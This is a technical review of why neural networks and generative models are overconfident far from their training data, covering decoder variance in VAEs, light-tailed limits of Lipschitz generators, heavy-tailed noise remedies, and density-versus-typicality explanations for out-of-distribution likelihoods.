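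The relative effects of extrapolation and overlap differed between datasets, which the averages don't show. For the network trained on clothing, extrapolation lowered AUROC by 0.097 and overlap lowered it by 0.015, whereas for the one trained on CIFAR-100 the reductions were 0.020 and 0.175. The estimate of overlap also includes any error in the fitted density. Neither problem was large in networks first trained on ImageNet and then adapted to a smaller task, which had an average AUROC of 0.995.

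These results are compatible with those of Hein and colleagues, because AUROC measures only how inputs rank by confidence. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues tested had a mean confidence of 80% on house numbers, which is far too high, yet it still separated them from photographs with an AUROC of 0.85. Pearce and colleagues state that their results do not concern calibration, adversarial examples or regression. Their reply weakens the claim that confidence away from the data carries no information, but the stated probabilities can still be wrong.

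In *Simplification Is All You Need Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2025), Tang, Hou and colleagues found that smaller and more nearly linear networks are less overconfident on unfamiliar images. They trained a small network to imitate a large one and, according to their slides, gradually turned some of its ReLUs into units that pass every input through unchanged. The theorem cannot explain the improvement, since it also applies to the simpler network. Even a network with no ReLUs, which has a single region, has confidence that tends to 1 along almost every ray. The improvement must come from images at moderate distances, which the theorem doesn't cover.

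### From class scores to decoder variance

Generative models contain the same kinds of network, but the theorem does not apply directly to their likelihoods. A density must integrate to one, so it cannot stay high in every direction of an unbounded space as a classifier's confidence can. Also, if the data do not determine the scores of unfamiliar images, as the extrapolation view holds, we would expect some scores to be too high and others too low. Nalisnick and colleagues instead found that the simpler images had the higher likelihood whichever set the model was trained on.

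The view fits predicted variance much better. A VAE's decoder can output a mean μ(z) and a variance σ²(z) for each latent code z. The density over images integrates to one for any variance, so normalization does not prevent the variance from being arbitrarily small at codes far from those of the training images.

Detlefsen and colleagues examined why maximum likelihood fits variances so badly. Near the data, the main problem is that estimating a variance takes more observations than estimating a mean. A mean can be fitted to a single observation, but it then passes through that observation, so the estimated variance is zero. With two observations and a fitted mean, maximum likelihood gives half the true variance on average. A network's mean is less flexible, but it can still pass too close to the examples where they are sparse.

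The usual training procedure makes this worse. It updates the network on small random batches, where an example often has no close neighbours, so its error helps estimate the mean but provides almost no information about the variance. The updates are also proportional to 1/(2σ²), so regions where the predicted variance is already small influence training most.

Away from the data, the variance depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, as in the empty corner of latent space that Miani described. Detlefsen and colleagues fitted six methods, including a Gaussian process, an ensemble and a Bayesian neural network, to 500 noisy points from the x·sin(x) curve. The true standard deviation of the noise grows from 0.3 at x = 0 to about 3 at x = 10. Only their own method reproduced this growth, did not underestimate the spread within the data and gave a large spread outside it.

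They found the same two faults in a VAE. The data came from two interlocking half-moons, mapped into four dimensions by functions that are hard for a small network to learn, so the decoder needed a good estimate of the variance to make up for its poor estimate of the mean. A standard VAE underestimated the variance, and its samples missed much of the detail in the data. In latent space, its variance was low along the two half-moons, as it should be, but arbitrary elsewhere.

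A Gaussian decoder with a free variance has a further problem, which is that its likelihood has no maximum. For an image x with D pixel values, the log-density is

log p(x|z) = −D log σ − ‖x − μ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

If the decoder reproduces a training image exactly, the error term is zero, and every halving of σ raises the log-density by D log 2. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2,129 nats, or one bit per dimension. The decoder could use half of the latent space to reproduce a single training image and the other half to give every other image some fixed density. The total log-likelihood would then grow without limit as σ shrank in the first half, even though the model had learned nothing more about images. Mattei and Frellsen showed in 2018 that the likelihood is ill-defined for this reason, according to *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (Segonne,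 Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg, 2022). Training is well-posed only if the variance has a lower bound.

Developers often avoid the problem by holding the variance constant or by treating pixel brightness as the probability of a white pixel. Detlefsen and colleagues also observe that the sample images in papers often show only the decoder's mean, without the noise specified by the model. They suspect this is because the variance is meaningless.

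### How β sets the decoder's confidence

Even a VAE without an explicit variance makes a claim about its own accuracy. A common training loss is

‖x − μ‖² + β · KL

where developers choose β by trial and error. The negative ELBO of a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance σ² is, up to a constant,

‖x − μ‖² / (2σ²) + KL

Multiplying this by 2σ² does not change where its minimum lies, and gives ‖x − μ‖² + 2σ² · KL. The two losses are the same if β = 2σ², so the implied variance is σ² = β/2.

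Choosing β therefore sets the standard deviation assumed for the decoder's error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, β = 1 implies a standard deviation of 0.71 for every pixel, which is most of the range from black to white. With β = 0.01 it is 0.07, or about 18 of the 256 brightness levels. The relation between β and the variance depends on how the code computes the error. If the loss contains half the squared error, the variance is β. If it contains the average squared error over the D pixel values and the full KL term, the variance is Dβ/2, which is 1,536 for a CIFAR-10 image with β = 1.

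This relation may also explain why the β-VAEs resisted adversarial attacks somewhat better. With a Gaussian decoder, raising β is the same as assuming less accurate reconstructions.

In *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2021) asked whether a VAE could learn the variance instead. They keep the term D log σ, which the loss above omits, and use a single variance for all pixels of all images. The D log σ term penalises a large variance and the error term penalises a small one, so training can balance the two. The table compares this with fixed values of β on SVHN. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better in the last two columns.

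| β | Implied standard deviation | Bound on negative log-likelihood | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 21 | 44.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | −3,186 | 27.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | −1,223 | 28.3 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1,381 | 70.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4,056 | 219.3 |
| learned (0.006) | 0.055 | −3,333 | 22.3 |

The decoder in the first row is overconfident. Its errors are much larger than a standard deviation of 0.022 implies, and dividing them by such a small variance makes the likelihood very poor. In the rows for β = 1 and β = 10, the variance implies errors far larger than those the decoder makes. The learned variance was close to the best hand-picked one and gave better results on both measures.

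Rybkin and colleagues then removed the need to learn the variance by gradient descent. For a given set of reconstructions, the variance with the highest likelihood is the average squared error, so they compute it from each batch during training and keep a running average for later use. On the face images of CelebA, the bound improved from −6,374 with gradient descent to −8,446 with this analytic variance, while the FID hardly changed (60.3 against 60.7).

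A decoder calibrated this way has the right spread on average over the training data, which solves the problem of vanishing variance. But it uses the same variance everywhere, so when it extrapolates to a latent code in an empty region, it is just as confident as it is about a code among the training images, where its reconstructions are far better.

The old difficulties returned when Rybkin and colleagues let the decoder predict one variance per pixel. They had to limit the variances to keep training stable. Even then, the images were much worse than with a single variance learned by gradient descent, with an FID of 159.3 on CelebA, although the likelihood bound of −7,814 was better. They suggest that the model concentrates on the pixels it can predict most precisely and neglects the rest of the image.

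### Making the variance grow away from the data

A direct way to correct the extrapolation is to build the desired behaviour into the architecture. Detlefsen and colleagues place a set of reference points among the training data and measure the distance δ from an input to the nearest one. The predicted variance is then

σ²(x) = (1 − ν(δ)) · σ²_network(x) + ν(δ) · η

where ν rises from about 0 at the reference points to 1 far away. Close to the data the network's own estimate counts, and far from them the variance approaches η, a value chosen in advance. The behaviour imitates that of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty also returns to a preset level away from the data. Laplacian autoencoders get a similar rise from uncertainty about the decoder's weights.

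Their complete method includes three other changes. It trains on batches of neighbouring examples, so that each variance estimate draws on several errors. It alternates between updating the mean and updating the variance. It also replaces the single predicted variance with a distribution over possible variances, which turns the Gaussian prediction into a Student-t distribution with heavier tails. With three degrees of freedom, a deviation of more than five times the scale has a probability of about 1.5%, compared with less than one in a million for a Gaussian.

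With all four changes, the VAE on the half-moons had low variance along the data and high variance everywhere else. On images, the average test log-likelihood rose from 1,915 to 2,018 nats for MNIST, from 1,481 to 1,567 for FashionMNIST, and from 1,809 to 1,891 for CIFAR-10. On SVHN it rose by 8 nats, about the margin of error.

Those test images come from the same source as the training images, so the gains are weak evidence about extrapolation. In a separate comparison on four regression datasets, the neighbouring batches and the distribution over variances contributed most, and the distance rule contributed less. The method also depends on straight-line distances, which Detlefsen and colleagues warn are often unreliable in high dimensions. A VAE reduces this problem because it can measure distances between latent codes instead of images. However, the data do not determine η, so the designer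 still chooses the uncertainty far from the training data, although the choice is now deliberate and cautious.

Student-t decoders on their own have had mixed results. Rybkin and colleagues tested the version that Takahashi and colleagues introduced in 2018. On SVHN it had a better bound than the decoder with a single learned variance (−3,659 against −3,349) but a worse FID (70.4 against 22.3). On CIFAR-10 its bound was much better and its FID slightly worse. Heavier tails reduce the penalty for large errors, which improves the likelihood, but they do not indicate where those errors will occur.

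Segonne and colleagues consider the distance rule hard to tune, so they train the variance directly in places where there are no data. They create what they call pseudo-inputs by moving training inputs step by step towards lower density. These points have no correct output to learn from, so training only pulls the predicted distribution of the variance towards a preset one. In a simple regression, pseudo-inputs just outside the data were enough to correct the variance much farther out. They train the mean first and then keep it fixed so that the extra training cannot damage it.

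In a VAE, the pseudo-inputs are latent codes used to train only the decoder's variance. Segonne and colleagues compared a VAE trained this way with a standard Gaussian VAE on three datasets. The table gives the test log-likelihood and the typical difference between an image and a reconstruction sampled from the decoder, including the decoder's noise.

| Dataset | Log-likelihood, standard | Log-likelihood, pseudo-inputs | Error, standard | Error, pseudo-inputs |
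|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2,216 | 2,350 | 0.171 | 0.158 |
| SVHN | 4,305 | 4,133 | 0.097 | 0.087 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,931 | 2,669 | 0.154 | 0.129 |

The sampled reconstructions improved on all three datasets, but the likelihood fell on the two colour image datasets. Segonne and colleagues suggest that one preset distribution of the variance does not suit every pixel and colour channel.

Segonne and colleagues also tested a VAE trained on FashionMNIST with MNIST digits. Earlier models had given the unfamiliar digits a higher likelihood than the clothing. They retrained the encoder on the digits while keeping the decoder fixed. The retrained encoder placed the digits in the high-variance region that now surrounded the clothing codes, and the likelihoods of digits and clothing separated clearly. Correcting the extrapolated variance did help with unfamiliar inputs in this case. The method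 needs an estimate of where the training data are dense, and a poor estimate can put the pseudo-inputs in the wrong places. In a VAE, the codes of the training images provide this estimate, which they found adequate in all their experiments.

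## The view that Gaussian latent variables make extremes too rare

A generative model can make extremes too rare even if its decoder's variance is right. Most models generate each sample by drawing Gaussian random numbers and using a network to turn them into data. According to the second explanation, starting with Gaussian numbers limits how often a model can produce very large values, whatever it has learned.

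Such a model can still match the centre of its data, because most training examples lie there and the network can reshape the central part of the Gaussian flexibly. Extremes are so few that missing them hardly changes the average training loss.

The limit matters for heavy-tailed data, in which large deviations become rare more slowly than exponentially. Often the probability of exceeding a large value t falls in proportion to t^(−α), where α is the tail index and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with α = 1, is a common test case. Among 10,000 standard Cauchy values, about 630 exceed 10 in absolute value and about six exceed 1,000. The probability that a standard Gaussian value exceeds 10 in absolute value is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³.

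### Why a network cannot turn light tails into heavy ones

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. Moving the input by one unit then changes the output by at most L units. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, show that every feed-forward network of finite size with the usual activation functions is Lipschitz. Each layer has a limited slope, and the slope of the whole network is at most the product of these limits.

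The increasing function that turns a standard Gaussian variable into a standard Cauchy variable is not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit. It maps 2, 3, 4 and 5 to about 14, 236, 10,000 and 1.1 million. Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that no Lipschitz function can turn a light-tailed variable into a heavy-tailed one.

A ReLU network preserves the shape of the Gaussian's tail because it is piecewise linear, the same property that drives a classifier's confidence to 1. Far enough out, the network is linear, so it only stretches and shifts the tail, as Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Pareto GAN*.

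A more general argument gives an explicit bound. Oriol and Miot (2021), in *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks*, set it out for a single output f(z) with median M. Half of the latent probability lies in the region where f(z) is at most M. Any point within a distance r of that region has an output of at most M + Lr, because f is Lipschitz. A larger output can come only from a point more than r away. By a result called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the probability of all such points is at most the probability that one standard Gaussian variable Z exceeds r, whatever the shape of the region. Writing t for Lr gives

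P(f(z) > M + t) ≤ P(Z > t/L)

The output is therefore no more likely than a Gaussian with standard deviation L to land more than t above its median, or more than t below it. The bound does not depend on the number of latent variables, so adding more does not loosen it.

The first theorem of Tam and Dunson extends this to a network with p outputs, such as the pixels of an image:

P(|u · (f(z) − E f(z))| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / (C² p L² ‖Σ‖))

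Here u is any direction in the output space, E f(z) is the average output, ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance of the latent variables in any direction, and C is an unspecified constant. As t grows, the probability that an output strays that far from the average falls at least as fast as it does for some Gaussian. The theorem covers GANs and the decoder mean of a VAE. *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* (Lafon, Naveau and Fablet, 2023) proves that a VAE's output is also light-tailed when its ReLU decoder adds Gaussian noise whose variance it predicts.

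Diffusion models require an extra argument because they add fresh noise throughout sampling. Tam and Dunson's fifth theorem treats the initial noise and all the later noise as one long Gaussian vector. Each denoising step is a Lipschitz function of that vector, so the whole process is too, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product L₁ · L₂ · … · L_T over the T steps. The vector is very long, but the bound does not depend on its length.

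Jaini and colleagues proved that a flow's output stays light-tailed if the scale factors in each layer are bounded and the shifts are Lipschitz. Some flows originally had exponential scale factors, which could produce heavier tails. These factors made training on heavy-tailed data unstable, so Jaini and colleagues used bounded ones.

Light tails make density too low far from the centre. This can explain why a model produces too few extremes, but not why it gives unfamiliar images too high a likelihood.

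### How far out the shortfall begins

The theorems hold for any amount of training data and any finite network, but they don't specify how large L is. For an output with median 0 and L = 10, the bound guarantees a shortfall relative to a Cauchy distribution only for values beyond about 22. With L = 1,000, it guarantees one only beyond about 3,800.

The guarantee can be weaker still for diffusion models. If each of 1,000 denoising steps had a Lipschitz constant of 1.01, the bound for all the steps together would be their product, about 21,000. The theorem implies that the model must eventually make extremes too rare, but this could happen only far beyond any storm or market crash that matters. Only experiments can show whether trained models fall short sooner.

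### What trained models produce

Tam and Dunson drew 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution and trained several GANs and a diffusion model on them. The GANs had different depths and numbers of latent variables. The generated points matched the centre of the distribution well but included no outlying values.

They also tried to train a VAE on the same points, but it did not converge. Even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, its loss often fluctuated by orders of magnitude. This is probably because a Gaussian decoder penalises the squared error, so one point thousands of units from the centre can outweigh all the others.

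Their second experiment used 4,096 days of returns on the S&P 500 and Dow Jones share indices, from January 2008 to April 2024. A GAN with 64 Gaussian latent variables reproduced the correlation between the two indices, but the returns it generated were much more concentrated than the real ones.

These comparisons rely on plots and do not measure the size of the shortfall. The theorem alone does not explain the shortfall. The largest of 10,000 standard Gaussian values is usually close to 4, so a network with a slope of about 10,000 between 3 and 4 could have matched the outliers in the Cauchy sample. The trained networks evidently did not learn such steep slopes. The Cauchy distribution is also an unusually hard test because it has no mean, which can disrupt training for reasons unrelated to the latent variables.

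Jaini and colleagues trained Real NVP, a flow with bounded scale factors, on data from a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom. They compared tails using a coefficient that is larger for heavier tails. It was 0.81 for the data but 0.15 for both the flow's samples and its Gaussian input noise. Yet the average log-likelihoods of the true and learned distributions on test data differed by only 0.13 nats, so a model can have a good average likelihood and still miss a heavy tail.

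### Heavy-tailed latent variables

The most direct remedy is to start from heavy-tailed noise, so the network only has to preserve the tail. Jaini and colleagues replaced the flow's Gaussian noise with a Student-t distribution and learned its degrees of freedom during training. The tail coefficient rose from 0.15 to 0.80, almost matching the data's. On five standard datasets, the change slightly improved the likelihood of a simple flow and made little difference to a more flexible one.

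The Pareto GAN of Huster and colleagues estimates the tail index α from the training data and uses noise with the same index:

Z = α · (U^(−1/α) − 1)

where U is uniform between 0 and 1. With α = 1, a U of 0.001 gives 999. If the data have several columns with different tail indices, the model raises each output to its own power to match them.

Huster and colleagues also had to change the training loss. They used the energy distance, which compares the average distance between real and generated points with the average distances within each group. If the data have no finite mean, these averages are infinite and the gradients are unstable. They therefore replaced each distance d with d^(1/γ), where γ is larger than 1/α, which makes the averages finite.

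The table gives the area between the tails of the real and generated data on a logarithmic plot, so lower is better. The first two datasets are times between keystrokes and daily views of Wikipedia articles. The third is artificial and has 1,000 columns.

| Noise and loss | Keystrokes | Wikipedia | 1,000 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 67.8 | 10.3 | – |
| Gaussian | 59.5 | 8.6 | 132 |
| Gaussian, output exponentiated | 41.0 | 9.5 | 216 |
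| Pareto, ordinary distance | – | – | 197 |
| Pareto, modified distance | 21.1 | 4.5 | 28 |

On the artificial data, Pareto noise with the ordinary distance gave worse tails than Gaussian noise, often producing a tail on only one side. Heavy-tailed noise helped only when used with a loss suited to it. Oriol and Miot also report that GANs with heavy-tailed noise are hard to train and numerically unstable.

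It is also difficult to model several quantities that become extreme together, as in a flood that affects a whole river. In an extreme sample, one latent variable is usually much larger than the others. A ReLU network is linear for such large inputs, so its outputs grow along a fixed direction. Lafon and colleagues proved that for non-negative data, the extremes concentrate along at most as many directions as there are latent variables.

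Their model avoids this by generating a sample's total size separately from each quantity's share of it. One VAE generates the size from a heavy-tailed, inverse-gamma latent variable. Its decoder's output scales with that variable when it is large, so the size has the same tail index. A second VAE generates the shares from Gaussian latent variables, which suffice because no share can exceed 1.

Lafon and colleagues tested the model on river flow at five stations in the Danube basin. They trained it on 730 daily measurements and kept another 17,486 for testing. The table shows how often the flow exceeded its 99th percentile at several stations at once, which never happened in the training data.

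| Stations above the 99th percentile | Test data | VAE for extremes | Standard VAE | Pareto GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.48% | 0.22% | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| Four | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0% | 0.13% |
| Five | 0.25% | 0.18% | 0% | 0.09% |

The new model extrapolated to floods absent from its training data, but it still underestimated how often they occur. The comparison with the Pareto GAN is less certain because Lafon and colleagues tuned that model by hand and acknowledge that their version may not be the best.

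The new VAE's initial weights were specially chosen so that training would converge. On artificial data with a tail index of 1.5, the learned index averaged 1.56, with a standard deviation of 0.2. It could be biased when training started far from the true value.

A VAE can also draw its latent variables from a Student-t distribution, whereas a Student-t decoder changes only the output noise. But *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (Pandey, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) notes that most tests of flows and VAEs with heavy-tailed latent variables have used small or artificial datasets.

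### Student-t noise in diffusion models

Pandey and colleagues applied the same idea to diffusion models, which work well on large images. They divide the usual Gaussian noise by √κ, where κ is a random positive number that averages 1. Each image gets a single κ, so a small κ enlarges all of the image's noise. The result is Student-t noise, which has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom ν. The network still learns to remove the noise by minimising a squared error, and the change can take as few as two lines of code.

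They tested the method on one-hour forecasts from a detailed archive of US weather. The table compares ordinary Gaussian diffusion with two values of ν. The tail mismatch is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of real and generated values in the tails.

| Variable | Noise | Spread-skill ratio | Tail mismatch | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid water in the air column | Gaussian | 0.203 | 0.715 | 4.473 |
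| | Student-t, ν = 5 | 0.305 | 0.665 | 4.361 |
| | Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.255 | 0.419 | 4.526 |
| Vertical wind | Gaussian | 0.865 | 0.345 | 0.664 |
| | Student-t, ν = 5 | 0.901 | 0.323 | 0.674 |
| | Student-t, ν = 3 | 1.045 | 0.111 | 0.734 |

Student-t noise improved the spread and the tails in every case, but forecasts of liquid water remained overconfident, with less than a third of the spread they needed. For vertical wind, the value of ν that gave the best tails increased the error by about 11%. Since the best ν depends on the variable and the measure, developers have to tune it.

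### Compressing the data before training

Another approach keeps the Gaussian noise and makes the data light-tailed instead. Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, replaces each value x with

sign(x) · log(1 + |x|)

then trains an ordinary flow-matching model on the results and reverses the transformation after sampling. The logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one. If P(X > t) = t^(−α), then P(log X > y) = e^(−αy). During training, the model sees the transformed data mixed with more and more noise. In the original units this amounts to raising the data to ever smaller powers, which gradually lightens their tail and gives the method its name.

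The transformation makes the network's task much easier. For Cauchy data, the function from noise to data has to rise by about 220 as the latent variable goes from 2 to 3, about 9,800 from 3 to 4, and about 1.1 million from 4 to 5. After the transformation, it has to rise by only 2.8, 3.7 and 4.7 over the same intervals.

Pachebat presents this as a way around the Lipschitz limit, because the exponential function at the end is not Lipschitz, but the required slope still grows without limit, though much more slowly. Huster and colleagues proved that exponentiating the output of a ReLU network with Gaussian noise gives a lognormal tail, which eventually falls faster than any power of t. The same reasoning applies to tail annealing whenever the learned flow is Lipschitz, so the shortfall remains but starts at much rarer events.

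In practice, its main advantage is stability. Pachebat compared it with two other flows on artificial data in which 70% of the columns had heavy tails. One was a version of Jaini and colleagues' flow with Student-t noise. The other, by Hickling and Prangle, adds a layer that converts Gaussian tails into power-law tails. The table shows how often training failed, counting a run as failed if the Wasserstein distance between real and generated values in the heavy-tailed columns exceeded 1.

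| Method | α = 1.5, 10 columns | α = 1.5, 100 columns | α = 2, 10 columns | α = 2, 100 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail annealing | 14% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Tail-converting layer | 32% | 46% | 1% | 12% |
| Student-t noise | 8% | 59% | 17% | 33% |

Tail annealing also had the lowest median error in the heavy-tailed columns. With 100 columns, its error was 0.233, against 0.349 for the tail-converting layer. It did worse in the Gaussian columns (0.080 against 0.047), even though it transforms only the columns whose estimated tail index is below 4. Reversing the logarithm magnifies errors exponentially, so a small error far out in the transformed data becomes a large one in the original units.

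### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather tests whether learned models can predict events beyond all earlier observations. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that AI models predicted record heat, cold and wind worse than physics-based models did. Olivetti and Messori found in 2024 that AI models did slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events.

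*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) attributes many of the reported weaknesses to comparisons between deterministic forecasts that estimate different quantities. For instance, a network trained to minimise squared error estimates the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the most extreme of them. It returns a single forecast and is not a generative model.

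Wessel and colleagues instead tested probabilistic AI models, which are generative in the broad sense that they represent a distribution of possible weather. These models clearly outperformed the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on heat extremes over land, including records, in every region and at every lead time examined. The AI models missed fewer records and were better calibrated in the tail, even when the European ensemble had been statistically corrected.

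This success is compatible with the light-tail theorems. A forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere, so a model can predict a record by shifting the centre of its distribution, without needing an extreme latent value. Temperature is also an easier test because it does not usually have a heavy tail. The theorems are more relevant to models that must generate extremes without such information, especially for heavy-tailed quantities such as river flow and financial returns.

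## The view that high density is mistaken for high probability

According to the third explanation, the model may represent its training data well, but people mistakenly treat a high density as a sign that an input is familiar.

The probability that a model generates a sample in a small region is about the density there multiplied by the region's volume, so a region with an enormous density can produce almost no samples if its volume is small enough. This would explain how a flow can assign very high likelihoods to digits or house numbers but never generate them.

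### Where samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie

A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre, or mode. The density at distance r from the mode is proportional to e^(−r²/2), but the volume at that distance grows in proportion to r³⁰⁷¹. How often samples fall at each distance depends on the product of the two, which peaks at r = √3071, or about 55. Nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the mode. The chance that a sample falls within 50 units is less than one in a trillion.

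In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the log-density at distance r from the mode is r²/2 lower than at the mode. For most samples r² is close to 3,072, so their log-density is about 1,536 nats lower than the mode's. Ranking inputs by density would therefore treat the mode as the most familiar point, even though samples almost never fall near it. For example, if the mode is a plain grey image, a typical sample looks like random noise.

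Information theorists call the region where samples do fall the typical set. Its definition uses the entropy H(p), which is the average of −log p(x) over samples from p. A sequence of N samples x₁, …, x_N is typical, for some small number ε, if

| −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₙ) − H(p) | ≤ ε

For large N, the typical sequences have a total probability above 1 − ε. For a single point x and a d-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the condition becomes

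½ · | d − ‖x − μ‖²/σ² | ≤ ε

which describes a thin shell of radius σ√d. In the example above, the left-hand side is 1,536 at the mode.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that image models behave in the same way. Under this conjecture, a model's typical set contains photographs like those it was trained on, while images of house numbers lie in a region with higher density but negligible volume. Lily Zhang and colleagues later disputed the conjecture.

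### Why images with less variance score higher

The Gaussian example does not explain why house numbers, of all things, should lie nearer the mode. Nalisnick and colleagues had derived a possible reason in their 2018 study. They approximated the model's log-likelihood by a quadratic function around an average image x₀. If the training data p and the unfamiliar data q both have x₀ as their mean, the constant and linear terms cancel, which leaves

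E_q[log p_θ(x)] − E_p[log p_θ(x)] ≈ ½ · Tr{ ∇² log p_θ(x₀) · (Σ_q − Σ_p) }

Here p_θ is the model, Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Near a peak, the log-density curves downwards in every direction, so images that vary less around the peak have a higher log-density on average.

They then applied the formula to constant-volume Glow, the version of the flow whose determinant term is the same for every input. With Gaussian latent variables of variance σ_z², the house numbers' advantage over CIFAR-10 photographs is about

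(1/2σ_z²) · [α₁²(61.9 − 49.6) + α₂²(59.2 − 52.7) + α₃²(68.1 − 53.6)]

Each of the three terms corresponds to one colour channel, and α₁, α₂ and α₃ depend on the network's weights. The first number in each bracket is the variance of CIFAR-10's pixel values and the second is SVHN's, both summed over the 1,024 positions in an image. In the first channel, these sums correspond to standard deviations of about 0.25 and 0.22 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

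All three brackets are positive and a square cannot be negative, so the formula gives house numbers the higher likelihood whatever the weights are. This would explain why neither early stopping nor averaging five models helped. It also explains why the effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers should still give photographs the lower likelihood. ImageNet has the largest variance of the datasets compared, and a model trained on it did give the others higher likelihoods. When Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the variance of photographs and house numbers by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood rose for both.

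The derivation relies on strong assumptions, and Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude. It treats the two datasets' means as equal, but they are only similar, differing by up to nearly 38 of the 256 brightness levels at individual positions. The quadratic is accurate only near the average image, but real photographs lie far from it. The derivation also treats neighbouring pixels as uncorrelated, although they are correlated, and sets the flow's second derivatives to zero, as if the flow were linear. The formula predicts the right direction in several cases, but this does not prove that variance is the cause.

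It also requires the latent density to be log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. Gaussian, Laplace and logistic distributions are log-concave, but a distribution with several separate peaks is not. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) tested such a distribution in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*. They argue that a continuous, invertible map cannot split a single peak into separate clusters, so it leaves a bridge of density between them where there are no data. In a two-dimensional test, points between two clusters had an average log-likelihood of −4.87 when the latent distribution had one Gaussian peak, not far below the training data's −3.25, and −40.11 when it had two.

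They then trained models on FashionMNIST pictures of trousers and sneakers, assigning each kind to its own peak in advance. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,648 to 2,822 for a VAE and from 1,372 to 2,680 for Glow, and both models now gave the digits a lower likelihood than the clothing. Training on only one kind of clothing with a single peak gave values between 1,578 and 1,977, so simpler training data alone did not produce the improvement.

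The method needs data that form compact, distant clusters. Even a single CIFAR-10 class was too varied, so Kamoi and Kobayashi trained on one cluster from each of two classes. The likelihood of house numbers fell, but only slightly for Glow. The reversal therefore depends partly on the latent distribution, but changing it has not solved the problem for varied photographs.

### How low entropy raises the likelihood

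An exact identity leads to a similar conclusion without the quadratic approximation. For any model p_θ and any source of data q,

E_q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(q ‖ p_θ) − H(q)

The average log-likelihood falls as the divergence between the data and the model increases, but it also falls as the entropy of the data increases. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) points out that simple data have low entropy, so their average likelihood can be high despite a large divergence. Training does not reveal the problem because the entropy of the training data does not depend on the model.

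The Glow experiments allow a rough calculation of entropy and divergence. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers, it scored 2.06 bits per dimension on test images of the same kind, so by the identity the entropy of those images is at most 2.06. The CIFAR-10 model scored 2.39 on the same images, so its divergence from them is at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits house numbers poorly, but their entropy is so low that they still score better than the photographs, which score 3.46. The photographs' score also combines entropy and divergence, in unknown proportions. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments to separate the two, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

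The identity concerns averages, but individual images often show the same pattern. Suppose the log-likelihood of a random unfamiliar image exceeds that of a random familiar one by μ on average, and the difference has standard deviation s. By Chebyshev's inequality, the unfamiliar image scores higher in at least a fraction 1 − s²/μ² of such pairs. If μ is three times s, this lower bound is about 89%.

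Dividing by the likelihood from a second model r removes the entropy, because

E_q[log p_θ(x) − log r(x)] = KL(q ‖ r) − KL(q ‖ p_θ)

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that this is why detectors based on likelihood ratios, including some that correct for image complexity, have worked better than likelihood alone. They also acknowledge that if familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap, a perfect model would give the unfamiliar ones zero density, so imperfect fit may be part of the problem.

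### High density on a thin surface

Kamkari and colleagues explain the reversal through the geometry around a single image rather than the entropy of a whole dataset. Natural images fill only thin surfaces within the space of all possible pixel values. A point's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from it while staying on the surface. It is 1 on a circle and 2 on a sphere.

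Their example is a three-dimensional model made of two Gaussians that are far apart. The familiar one has probability 1 − δ and standard deviations σ, σ and ε along the three axes. The unfamiliar one has a tiny probability δ and standard deviations ε, σ and ε. Since ε is much smaller than σ, the first is a thin sheet with intrinsic dimension 2, and the second is a thin thread with intrinsic dimension 1. The densities at their centres are

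familiar: (1 − δ) / ((2π)^(3/2) · σ²ε)

unfamiliar: δ / ((2π)^(3/2) · σε²)

For small δ, the density is higher at the unfamiliar centre whenever ε is smaller than σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the density there is 100 times higher, but only one sample in a million comes from that region.

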